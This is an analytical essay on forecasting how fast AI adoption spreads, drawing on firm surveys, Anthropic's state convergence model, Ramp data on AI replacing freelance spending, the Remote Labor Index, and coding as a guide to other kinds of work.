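The broadest measures of AI adoption include many firms that use it only lightly. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports from a Census supplement that 64% of the firms using AI had changed nothing about the business in order to use it. These firms resemble factories that replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the old shafts. About 15% of the firms using AI had built new workflows.

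Stricter definitions give much lower figures, even for the biggest companies. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that 11% of these firms had AI deeply integrated into their processes in 2025 and another 10% used it to produce goods or deliver services. By contrast, Benaich cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function.

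### Computers and the internet

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that AI is spreading faster than the personal computer and the internet did. Figures for use at work support the comparison with the computer. Goldschlag notes that 24.6% of employed adults used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC. Three years after ChatGPT's release, 41% of workers used generative AI.

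The computer also spread slowly from there, reaching a share of 49.8% only in 1997. This gives a speed of 0.09 a year, about a third of AI's speed among workers. If AI spread at the computer's speed from November 2025, with a ceiling of 100%, 52% of workers would use it five years later. At AI's own recent speed, 73% would.

These comparisons depend heavily on the measure and the starting date. Office computers were in use long before 1981, and machine learning was in use before ChatGPT, so an earlier starting date for either would make its spread look slower. Counting firms instead of workers mostly removes AI's lead over the computer. By coincidence, the Census figure for early October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT, was also 24.6%.

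Technologies that need no new equipment are probably a better comparison for AI. Goldschlag cites social media use, which rose from 5% of American adults in 2005 to over 40% in 2010, a diffusion speed of about 0.5 a year. AI's speed in the Census and Ramp data is similar. Industrial robots spread much more slowly. The first was put to use in 1961, and sixty years later 12% of American manufacturing plants had robots.

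### Equal use in every state

In January 2026, Anthropic forecast that people in every American state would use its Claude models about equally within two to five years. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They give each state an index, its share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population. An index of 1 means a state uses Claude as much as its working-age population would predict, and an index of 2 means twice as much.

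Their model assumes that every state is heading for an index of 1 and closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each quarter, measured in logarithms:

ln(index next quarter) = β × ln(index this quarter)

β is the fraction of the gap between states that remains after each quarter. The gap never shrinks if β = 1 and vanishes in one quarter if β = 0. After n quarters it is β^n times its original size, so half of it is gone after ln(0.5)/ln(β) quarters and 90% after ln(0.1)/ln(β) quarters.

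| Source of β | β | Half the gap closed | 90% closed | Index after a year, starting from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for twentieth-century technologies | 0.99 | 17 years | 57 years | 1.95 |
| Estimate corrected for sampling noise | 0.89 | 1.5 years | 4.9 years | 1.54 |
| Simple regression | 0.77 | 8 months | 2.2 years | 1.28 |

Appel and colleagues estimated β by comparing the states' indexes in August 2025 with those in November. The simple regression gave 0.77, and their estimates imply that 90% of the gap would close in roughly two to five years. A cruder calculation gave a similar result. The Gini coefficient, an inequality measure that is zero when all states are equal, fell from 0.37 to 0.32 in those three months. If it kept falling by 0.05 a quarter, it would reach zero in a little under two years.

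The simple regression has a built-in bias towards fast convergence. Anthropic calculates the indexes from a sample of conversations, so in a small state chance can make use look unusually high in August. In November the state will probably be closer to its true level, and the regression treats this as convergence. In a standard model of such errors,

measured β = true β × (true variance / total variance)

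where the total includes the noise. If noise made up 23% of the variance in the August indexes, the regression would give 0.77 even if no state had moved at all. If the true β was 0.89, noise of about 13% would be enough.

Appel and colleagues corrected for this with an instrument, a second variable that is related to Claude use but should be unrelated to the sampling errors. Their instrument was how closely each state's mix of occupations resembles the mix of work people do with Claude. They used it to predict each state's August index, then used the prediction in place of the noisy index. This gave an estimate of 0.89, or 0.86 with states weighted by working-age population. Both estimates are imprecise: 0.89 differs from 1 only at the 10% significance level, and 0.86 does not differ significantly even at that level. The states may therefore not have been converging at all.

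The instrument also reveals a problem with assuming that every state will converge to 1. In the same report, the share of computer and mathematical workers alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the differences in use between states, and those workers will not spread evenly across the country in five years. If states with many programmers keep using Claude more, each state will approach its own level, and the gaps could shrink quickly for a while and then stop. Fisher and Pry similarly assumed a common endpoint when they set every ceiling at 100%.

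In March, Anthropic (2026) added one more quarter of data, from February, and roughly doubled the forecast to between five and nine years. If "roughly equal" still means that 90% of the gap has closed, β is now between 0.89 and 0.94. States were still converging, though more slowly, with the top five states' share of use per person down from 30% in August to 24%.

One would expect this if part of the first quarter's change was noise. Claude's spread across states may also partly reflect its growing share of the AI market, which would not help much in forecasting AI use in general. The FRED Blog notes that payments to Anthropic by Ramp's customers grew much faster in early 2026, and Anthropic reports a wave of more casual users from about February.

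The model does not hold for countries. The gaps between countries hardly changed between August and November, and by February the 20 countries with the highest use accounted for 48% of use per person, up from 45%. Based on these figures, β is about 1 or slightly above, which means use would never become equal across countries.

Appel and colleagues had described two to five years as about ten times faster than the spread of important twentieth-century technologies, and the revised forecast would still be more than five times faster. But their benchmark, about 50 years, is how long hiring for jobs related to new technologies took to spread across the country. Opening a website in another state is much easier than moving an industry there, so AI use would probably look fast on this comparison even if it were spreading at an ordinary pace for software.

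For the latest update of the index, published in June, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations at a higher rate and counted ordinary chats together with those in Cowork, a newer product. An estimate of β that combined the June data with earlier quarters would have to allow for both changes, just as estimates from the Census series have to allow for its new wording.

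## Freelance work and spending on AI

The surveys of firms and states measure who uses AI, but not whether it has taken work from anyone. Measuring that requires a market where clients can either hire a person for a job or have a model do it. Online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr come close, because clients pay for separate pieces of work, such as a translated manual or a logo, and can stop hiring without dismissing anybody.

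### Ramp's payment records

Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used the payment records of Ramp, where he works, to follow firms that had bought freelance work in each of the first two quarters of 2022. For each quarter from mid-2021 to the third quarter of 2025, he measured the share of their spending that went to seven freelance marketplaces and the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic. He left out Google, Meta and Microsoft because he could not separate spending on their AI products from spending on their other products.

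Between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the freelance share of firms' spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14% and the AI share rose from 0% to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that bought freelance work in the spring of 2022 bought none three years later. The freelance share fell partly because firms' other spending grew, but by the third quarter of 2024 freelance spending was shrinking in dollars too.

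Stevens then sorted the firms into four groups by how much of their spending had gone to freelancers before ChatGPT. The firms that had relied on freelancers most shifted to AI earliest and most. By the third quarter of 2025, their AI share had risen 0.8 percentage points more than at the firms that had relied on freelancers least, and their freelance share had fallen 15 points more. In the next group down, the freelance share fell by two points.

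From these changes he estimated that three cents of AI spending replaces a dollar of freelance spending in the top group, and 30 cents does in the next. (Dividing 0.8 by 15 would give about five cents for the top group.) Ramp's *AI's first substitution* puts the true figure somewhere between three and 30 cents.

The design probably exaggerates the switch from freelancers to AI. Every firm in the sample was buying freelance work in early 2022, so some would have stopped by 2025 even without AI, and the sample leaves out firms that started later. The top group has the same problem as the American states in Anthropic's data. A firm with one unusually large freelance project in the spring of 2022 lands in the top group, and its share falls when the project ends. Stevens found that this group's freelance spending was higher in late 2021 than in early 2022, so it was already falling before ChatGPT,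 but he points out that the later drop was much larger and lasted.

### A Fisher-Pry line through the shares

Two dates are enough to draw a Fisher-Pry line. In the third quarter of 2025 the firms spent about 20 times as much on AI as on freelancers, so AI had 95% of the combined spending. At the starting date AI's share was 0%, and zero has no logarithm, so the forecaster has to assume a small positive share. The table uses 0.005%, about the largest share that would still round to zero, and 0.0005%.

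| | AI began at 0.005% of spending | AI began at 0.0005% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (b) per year | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Takeover time | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Midpoint | March 2024 | July 2024 |
| AI's forecast share of the combined spending, third quarter of 2026 | 99.4% | 99.7% |

Both lines show freelancers almost gone by the autumn of 2026, which makes little sense in dollars. The ratio of AI to freelance spending grows eightfold in a year at a speed of 2.1, so if freelance spending held at 0.14%, AI would have to take 23% of everything these firms spend. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) that the number of projects on Upwork fell by 19% in the first half of 2026. That is a steep fall, but most of the market remained.

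### Shares of money and shares of work

One reason the line misleads is that AI is so much cheaper than a freelancer. If AI does half of a firm's copywriting at three cents on the dollar, it gets only 3% of the copywriting budget. In general, if AI charges r for work that costs a dollar from a freelancer, then

ln(ratio of AI to freelance money) = ln(ratio of AI to freelance work) + ln(r)

The money line runs 3.5 below the work line when r is 0.03, and 1.2 below it when r is 0.30. For a substitution with a speed of 0.5 a year, the midpoint in money would come seven years after the midpoint in work if r is 0.03, and about two and a half years after it if r is 0.30. The slope is unaffected as long as r stays constant. If AI's price halves every year relative to freelancers' rates, the slope in money is 0.69 a year too low, so a substitution with a true speed of 1.2 a year appears to have a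 speed of 0.5.

Applying this correction to Ramp's data gives an absurd answer. At three cents on the dollar, AI spending of 2.85% of the firms' total would have replaced freelance work worth 95% of that total, about 140 times as much as they ever paid freelancers. So most of the AI spending did not replace freelance work. The freelance share fell by 0.52 points, and replacing all of that would have cost between 0.016% of total spending (at three cents) and 0.16% (at 30 cents). That is at most about 5% of what the firms paid OpenAI and Anthropic. The rest went to other uses, presumably including tools for their own programmers and AI features in their products.

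A better estimate of AI's share of the old freelance work is 0.52/0.66, or 79%. Even that is too high if some of the firms would have stopped hiring freelancers anyway, and it assumes that the amount of work stayed the same.

The three-cent figure also leaves out the cost of employees' time. Suppose an employee replaces a $200 freelance job with $6 of AI and an hour of work that costs the firm $50. The firm then spends 28 cents for every dollar it would have paid the freelancer. Stevens notes that he also can't observe other costs, such as the pay of engineers hired to build and maintain AI systems.

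Freelancers' prices are changing too. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study in which Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's launch, hourly rates became a better predictor of who got hired, while profiles, education and ratings became worse ones. Demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers, which lowers freelancers' total share of spending faster than their share of the work. In the categories most exposed to AI, demand fell by only about 7%. A forecaster who took that 7% as AI's share would place the substitution near its start, whereas one who used Ramp's 79% would place it well past the midpoint.

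The Fisher-Pry model also applies only if the amount of work stays the same, but AI seems to be creating some freelance work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Upwork, compared Upwork postings that involve AI with others of the same type and month. The AI postings offered about 52% more for fixed-price projects. Their hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but clients bought 41% more hours in the first 90 days, so the projects were bigger rather than better paid. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) describes new demand for people to repair what AI has produced.

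The number of freelance contracts can grow faster than spending on them. According to Huxiu, Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, but the average contract paid 13% less, so total spending on them rose by about 65%.

Some freelance work may have moved to employees. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked Ramp payment data to employment records for 21,559 firms. Firms that spent heavily on AI per employee had about 10% more staff over the two years after adopting it than similar firms that had not yet adopted it. Light spenders showed no clear change. The difference may not be entirely due to AI, because firms that adopt AI were already growing faster than others.

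### Which categories fell first

Freelance writing and translation work declined soon after ChatGPT's launch. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites research showing that jobs and active freelancers both declined in these categories, but jobs declined faster, so the remaining freelancers faced more competition. A separate paper, *AI and Jobs* (2023), matched translators with freelancers in construction design and found that translators' earnings from translation fell by 30%.

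The same paper found that web developers gained work. It explains the difference with an inflection point, where AI becomes good enough to compete with the people in an occupation. Improvements in AI help them before then and hurt them afterward. Translation had passed that point by late 2022, but web development had not. Freelancers seem to have judged the market the same way, since *“Generate” the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found them shifting their bids from text jobs to programming. But the early evidence on programming was mixed. Another study from the period, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, found large declines in postings for coding and image creation as well as writing.

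In later figures, the data company Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects in 2025, according to Huxiu, and Chin and colleagues give each category's share of all postings.

| Category | Soon after ChatGPT | Projects posted in 2025 | Share of postings, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Fell | −32% | Content writing: 1.8% to 1.3% |
| Translation | Fell | −20% | Changed by less than 0.1 points |
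| Programming | Mixed | −27% (IT and networking) | Web development down 2.0 points, mobile development up 2.3 points |
| Graphic design | Image jobs fell | – | 10.6% to 10.5% |

A forecaster in 2023 who used the early categories to predict the later ones would have been right about the direction. Translators' losses were a better guide to web developers' future than the developers' own early gains. But the early categories did not show when programming would start to decline, and they could not have shown that web development would shrink while mobile development grew. They were also a poor guide to speed, since writing began falling at least two years before IT and was still falling faster in 2025.

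AI cannot explain all of the declines. Projects fell in 11 of the 12 main categories in 2025, which suggests that demand also weakened across Upwork as a whole. A category's share of postings does not reflect this overall decline. Graphic design kept nearly the same share, but if total postings fell by 19% over the same year, it lost about a fifth of its projects.

Chin and colleagues tested for substitution across 63 categories by checking whether work that people often do with ChatGPT lost share on Upwork. The expected pattern held in 43 categories, counting those with little ChatGPT use that gained share. Another 14 lost share despite little ChatGPT use, and six gained share despite frequent use. Both measures divide by the category's share of postings in early 2023. An error in that figure pushes them in the same direction, which would tend to hide substitution, so the true pattern may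 be stronger. The pattern is less useful for forecasting because the ChatGPT data come from late 2025, when most of the changes had already happened.

### The Remote Labor Index

AI could take over only the freelance work it can do, and that limit is moving quickly. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, most of them from Upwork freelancers. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents get the same brief and files, and three human judges decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

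In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, about six cheap ones that together made up 1.2% of the total price. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8% by about June 2026. The table compares later scores with a straight line and a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, both drawn through those two scores. The last score is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the second-to-last is from Scale Labs, which runs the judging.

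| Date | Best agent | Actual | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 33% | 22% |
| Early November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 40% | 24% |

The straight line looked right in October, and the logistic curve looked right a month later. Scores jump with each new model, so results from a single date are weak evidence of which method is better. The test conditions have also changed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists an AI budget of $30 per project for the original tests. The Center for AI Safety later raised it to $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, and added a second agent to criticize the work before submission.

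The budget matters because a client who tries AI first pays for the failures too. At $150 an attempt, trying AI on a project with the average freelance price of $633 saves money only if it succeeds more than 24% of the time. The best score was below that in June and well above it in November. For a $200 project, the threshold is 75%. These figures overstate the cost, since $150 is a maximum and clients can choose projects AI is good at. Huxiu reports that contracts of $500 or less have in fact suffered most on Upwork. Many of those jobs need only a chatbot and a few minutes of the client's time.

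This also helps to explain how the firms in Ramp's data cut their freelance share by 79% by the third quarter of 2025, when the best agent could match professionals on only one project in 40. The index measures AI working alone, and an employee with a chatbot can replace a freelancer long before an agent can. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to how much work clients could hand over to AI completely, but substitution can exceed that amount.

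Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and those whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the included projects are well defined and self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession's work. Freelancers, for example, often have to find out what the client wants before there is a brief.

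## Writing software and other kinds of work

Writers and translators lost work on the freelance marketplaces before programmers did, although programmers were ahead in using AI. Writing software remains the most common use of Anthropic's Claude models, so programmers may seem to offer an early view of what will happen to other people who work at a screen. Anthropic has called the experience of its own engineers a possible "harbinger of broader societal transformation", while noting that they get new tools early and work in a fairly stable field.

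Programmers' experience with AI could help predict which kinds of work will adopt it next, how quickly, or how extensively. The evidence is quite different for each.

### The record for coding

Anthropic samples Claude conversations and matches each one to a task in the O\*NET database. The table shows the share matched to tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, which are mostly coding. Businesses and developers use the API to build Claude into their own software.

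| Sample | Chat (Claude.ai) | API |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 40% | – |
| August 2025 | – | 44% |
| November 2025 | 34% | 46% |
| February 2026 | 35% | about 50% |

The figures up to November come from Appel and colleagues. The last API figure follows from the 14% rise since August that Anthropic reported in March. (Anthropic also reported an 18% fall in chat over the same months. That would put chat at about 43% in August, above its supposed peak in March, so the chat figures may not be fully comparable.)

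In 2025, much of the work of AI coding was moving from chat to coding agents such as Claude Code, which open the user's files, change them and run the result. Claude Code's traffic goes through the API, where it soon became a large part of the total, so a forecaster who followed only the chat figures would have concluded that AI coding peaked in March 2025. Coding agents resemble a new generation of memory chips, which takes customers from the old one while the whole market grows.

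These shares also don't measure adoption rates. If the number of chats doubled between March and November 2025, coding chats rose by 70% even though their share fell. On the API, the share can overstate how much coding work is done, because Claude Code splits one job into many small requests and Anthropic's method can label each one as a separate task.

Surveys of workers measure adoption more directly. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) cites an American survey from 2024 in which nearly half of workers in computer and mathematical occupations used generative AI, compared with one in eight in personal services. Bick and colleagues found 87% adoption in late 2025, but only among computer and information research scientists, a small part of the computer and mathematical group, so the two figures can't show how fast adoption grew.

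Depth of use has grown quickly at Anthropic. According to company figures cited in State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. If the earlier share was 3%, the Fisher-Pry formula gives a speed of 3.9 a year and a takeover time of just over a year. At the speed found for AI use in the Census survey, about 0.5 a year, a takeover would last almost nine years.

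That comparison overstates how much human coding Claude has replaced, because the amount of code also grew. If engineers used to write 100 units of code a month, and they still write 100 while Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80% even though it has replaced nothing. Anthropic's engineers produce more code per person than before, so some of Claude's 80% must be extra code. The figure also counts code rather than people, and the article was written to correct a viral post that had misreported it as 80% of engineers.

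### Which work comes first

Programmers would not have been the first to adopt AI if the order depended on the models' technical ability. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks that involve text and that GPT-4 judged AI could speed up by at least 10%. The study used only written examples that people with experience of the work judged realistic. The same people rated the models' answers from 1 to 9, as a manager might, with 7 or more meaning the answer was usable without edits. The study collected over 60,000 ratings.

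| Kind of work | Answers usable without edits | Average time a person needs (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Health practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 |
| Office and administrative support (includes customer service) | 63.9% | 3.2 |
| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 |

Only three of the 22 job families had lower success rates than computing, partly because computing tasks were much longer. The test also left out the main strength of coding agents, since the models had to answer in at most 700 words and could not open files or run programs. A forecaster who ranked kinds of work by these scores would have expected office staff and nurses to adopt AI before programmers.

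A measure of exposure, which estimates how much of a job AI could speed up, predicts AI use better. Henseke used a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries and sorted their occupations into five groups by exposure. Computing professionals were the most exposed, followed by legal, social and cultural professionals. The share of workers using AI rose from 1.5% in the least exposed group to almost 25% in the most exposed. About half of the effect of exposure disappeared once Henseke controlled for education, computer use, industry and other differences between workers and workplaces.

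The order of sectors by AI use also appears to last. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, compared 19 sectors of the American economy. In 2017, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services ranged from 1.5% in agriculture to 7.1% in the information sector, which includes software. Across the sectors, these shares had a correlation of 0.89 with the shares of firms using AI in 2025–26. The information sector still had the highest share in the Census survey in 2026.

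This is an impressive result across eight years in which the technology changed completely. But it compares sectors, so it does not show that AI use in coding predicts AI use in, say, customer service. When Gan weighted the 2017 figures by employment, the correlation fell to 0.32, because a few large firms in retail, transport and manufacturing dominate that measure. The 2017 AI shares also correlated at 0.92 with cloud computing use and 0.90 with specialized software use, so they may mostly reflect which sectors adopt new digital tools early.

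The order is less stable within sectors. Gan also measured the share of each industry's jobs that went to AI specialists in 2016. This share had a correlation of 0.57 with later AI use across 45 industries, but only 0.21 among industries in the same sector.

Even a perfect correlation between sectors' early and later adoption rates would not determine how fast adoption spreads or where it levels off. If 2%, 4% and 6% of firms in three sectors used AI in 2017, the correlation would be exactly 1 whether the later shares were 10%, 20% and 30% or 18%, 20% and 22%. The leading sector's share would be three times the last sector's in the first case and about 1.2 times in the second.

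The order in which AI affects sectors and broad groups of occupations looks fairly predictable. Forecasters should still specify whether they are ordering them by AI use or by loss of work, because AI use can spread early in an occupation that loses work late, as programmers' experience on freelance marketplaces suggests.

### How fast the others follow

The best argument for a common speed is that AI seems to be improving at a similar rate across many kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues describe the log-odds that a model succeeds as

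log-odds of success = α + δ × (model's release date) + β × log₁₀(time a person needs)

Here δ is the yearly improvement and β is the penalty for longer tasks. Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and with few exceptions the gains were similar across job families. Mertens and colleagues call this a "rising tide". The alternative is a "crashing wave", in which models quickly go from almost always failing at a group of tasks to almost always succeeding.

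For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the spring of 2024 to just over 70% in the summer of 2025. That makes δ a little under 0.4 a year. Mertens and colleagues extend the trend and project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of the tasks by 2030. They treat this as a fast scenario because it assumes progress continues at its recent pace.

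AI progress in software may still have come as a crashing wave. Earlier research by METR, a group that tests AI models, used mostly programming and research tasks and found that success fell much more steeply as tasks got longer. METR estimated β at −1.08, compared with −0.27 for Mertens and colleagues. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of a certain length, METR's estimate implies a 34% success rate on tasks ten times as long, while the other implies 53%. If models improved enough to do the longer tasks as well as they now do the shorter ones, their success rate on the longer tasks would therefore rise by 26 percentage points in METR's kind of work, but by only 7 points in the kind Mertens and colleagues studied.

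Mertens and colleagues concluded that neither errors in their task times nor METR's very short tasks were enough to explain the gap. They think the more important reason may be that METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, have definite answers. Computing tasks in their own data had a β of −0.29, close to the average, which supports that explanation. This result also suggests that the parts of programming with definite answers may have changed unusually quickly.

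AI can improve equally fast at different kinds of work without being adopted equally fast in each. Mertens and colleagues gave the models all the information they needed, whereas a firm has to find that information and connect its systems, and may face legal limits. Lee (2026) argues in *Position* that "capability does not imply adoption", because use also depends on costs, data, managers and workers' acceptance. In a survey of over 500 technical leaders for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 46% named integration as a challenge in scaling up AI agents, 42% named data quality and 39% named change management. Programmers face fewer of these obstacles because much of their work is already in files that an agent can read, and they can build the missing connections themselves.

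Agents have spread beyond programmers at Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that as agents spread through the company, it produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose as they took up new AI tools. By August 2026, agents that employees used interactively worked six hours for every hour of employees' time.

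In this company, coding seems to have helped the other departments directly. According to Fast Company Middle East, employees save working methods as "Skills", sets of instructions that colleagues can reuse. Someone in finance who finds a good way to review contracts can share it with everyone else, and a marketer with no coding background can build a design tool in the company's software. Anthropic's research on Claude Code found that success depended on how well people understood their problem, not on whether they had trained as programmers. If that is right, better coding agents speed up other kinds of work too, much as better motors made it worthwhile to redesign factories.

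But these are employees of the company that makes the tool, and many were probably keen on AI before they joined. Rising output also doesn't measure how quickly agents took over the work. To compare the sales department's curve with the engineers', a forecaster would need the share of each department's work that agents did at several dates.

Use by Anthropic's business customers is also growing outside coding. Office and administrative tasks rose from 10% of API use in August 2025 to 13% in November. Automated sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled their shares between November and February, but Anthropic chose these examples because they had grown so much, so they are weak evidence about the typical task. Delegation does not always increase. The share of chats in which people handed Claude a whole task fell from 39% in August 2025 to 32% in November.

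The speed of AI adoption in coding is therefore a poor guide to its speed in other work. The known differences mostly point towards slower adoption elsewhere, although a long delay is less likely because AI is improving at most kinds of office work at once.

### How far AI use can go

Programmers could hand over so much work to AI partly because computers can check much of their code. They write tests that run in seconds, and they can restore the previous version if a change causes trouble. A lawyer, by contrast, can't easily take back a brief filed with an invented citation.

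Gan has a simple model of this difference. Let m be the share of checking that a machine can do, and let c be the share of the remaining work that people have time to check. Then

share of output checked = m + (1 − m) × c

Suppose a machine can check 80% of a firm's code but only 10% of its legal drafts, and staff now check the rest. If AI increases the output of both fivefold and the number of staff stays the same, c, the share of the remaining checking that staff can do, falls from 1 to 0.2. The firm can still check 84% of its code, but only 28% of its legal drafts. If it refuses to use unchecked drafts, the number of lawyers limits how much AI drafting it can use, and a better model will not raise that limit much.

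People can sometimes expand their capacity to check work. Gan cites ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, where submissions sent to review rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. Reviews rose 16-fold, which kept the number per paper at about four, partly because the conference began in 2025 to require each submission to have an author registered as a reviewer. But the average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026. Courts and hospitals would find it harder to recruit checkers in this way.

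Even at Anthropic, staff still have to check agents' work despite automated testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which suits a firm with many programmers.

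The four kinds of work that forecasters most often compare with coding differ in how easily people can check the output and undo mistakes.

- **Customer service.** Many mistakes are cheap to correct, since a company can refund a customer or pass a complaint to a person. Automated support for payment and billing problems was already common in Claude's API traffic in 2025.
- **Office administration.** Businesses use Claude to handle email, documents, customer records and scheduling. Software can check some of this, such as whether a date is free, but not whether a letter strikes the right tone.
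- **Law.** Exposure is high, but the models did worst here in the tests by Mertens and colleagues, and a lawyer remains responsible for the result.
- **Health.** The models did well on written tasks, but many decisions are hard to reverse and require a licence. About a quarter of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in October 2026, roughly the national average. That figure counts a clinic that uses AI for appointment letters in the same way as one that uses it for diagnosis.

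Surveys of workers may badly underestimate AI's share of customer service and office work. Bick and colleagues find, for example, that receptionists rarely use AI. But if a company's AI answers routine questions before they reach the front desk, it does part of the receptionist's job without the receptionist using it. Programmers direct their agents themselves, so surveys are more likely to count that use. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025), 77% of businesses' use of Claude through the API followed patterns of automation rather than collaboration.

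The European survey also suggests that ceilings will depend on more than the task. Henseke found that exposure led to more use among workers with a university-level education, those whose jobs involve abstract problems, and those with a say in how their workplace is run. The size of the workplace made no difference. Exposure also led to more use in countries where more people work at computers and get training. Programmers tend to have most of these advantages, so a ceiling based on programmers would probably be too high for equally exposed workers who lack them. In the most exposed fifth of European jobs, three quarters of workers were not using AI in 2024, but that was less than two years after ChatGPT's release and the share has surely fallen since.

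AI adoption has not yet reached a ceiling in any kind of work, so forecasters have no observed ceiling to apply from one kind to another, and coding may not reach one for years. Differences in how work is checked are a reason to expect separate ceilings for different kinds of work, but forecasters cannot yet estimate those ceilings from these differences.

### One curve for every task

Some forecasts ignore these differences. The one in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* covers 236 American occupations in finance, law, health care, sales and office work, and predicts how exposed each will be to AI agents in five metropolitan areas from 2025 to 2030. Its score for an occupation adds up three numbers multiplied together for each task, and then multiplies the result by the region's adoption level, V:

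score = V(region, year) × Σ (importance × AI ability × workflow coverage)

Workflow coverage, V, is the degree to which an agent can do a task without handing it back to a person. It follows a logistic curve. In San Francisco the curve has a speed of 0.85, a ceiling of 92% and a midpoint in early 2024. In New York it has a speed of 0.48, a ceiling of 78% and a midpoint in late 2025. Every task in a region has the same V, whether a credit analyst or a judge does it.

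Because V is the same for all tasks, the sum is a fixed number for each occupation, called here its base score. Credit analysts, judges and a few others share the highest base score, about 0.51. An occupation enters the "moderate risk" band when its full score, which is V times its base score, reaches 0.35, so its base score must be at least 0.35/V.

| Region and year | V | Base score needed | Occupations at moderate risk |
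|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2027 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 70.8% |
| Seattle, 2027 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0% |
| New York, 2027 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0% |
| San Francisco, 2030 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 93.2% |
| Seattle, 2030 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 60.2% |
| New York, 2030 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 2.5% |

The large contrast between San Francisco and Seattle in 2027 depends on the threshold. Seattle's legal occupations have an average score of 0.33 that year, just below it. Since most base scores are close together, a small rise in V pushes many occupations past the threshold at once. If each task had its own curve, occupations would cross at different times, and some might never cross.

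The same crowding makes the forecast very sensitive to the assumed speed. With a speed of 0.40 in San Francisco instead of 0.85, V in 2027 is 0.69 and 2.5% of occupations are at moderate risk. With a speed of 1.20, V is 0.89 and the share is 87.3%. The paper concludes that the timing is uncertain but the ranking of the regions is robust. That ranking follows from the assumptions, because San Francisco has the earliest midpoint, the highest ceiling and the fastest curve in every scenario.

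The ranking of occupations is also the same in every region and year, because V multiplies them all equally. The top of the list therefore includes judges, although, according to the paper, the constitution protects their jobs. If judges' tasks had a ceiling half as high as everyone else's, their San Francisco score for 2030 would fall from 0.47 to below 0.24. Credit analysts, financial examiners, insurance underwriters and personal financial advisers also rank near the top. Gan classes all four as mostly evaluating rather than producing, and a need for human checking could lower the ceiling for such work.

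The starting level is also hard to believe. The formula puts V in San Francisco at about 0.62 in early 2025, when fewer than one in ten American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services. San Francisco was no doubt ahead of the country, but the Census figure covered all kinds of AI, and agents were only one of them.

The paper checked its scores against changes in employment from 2023 to 2024 in 296 combinations of occupation and region. The rank correlation was practically zero (−0.04) overall, but −0.40 in sales. Employment in San Francisco's administrative services later fell sharply, but many things besides AI could have caused that. The paper also predicted that the correlation would strengthen to below −0.15 in the data for 2024 to 2025. Even if it does, the result will provide little evidence about the S-curve. Multiplying every score in a region by the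 same V doesn't change their ranks, so a rank correlation within a region tests only the base scores.

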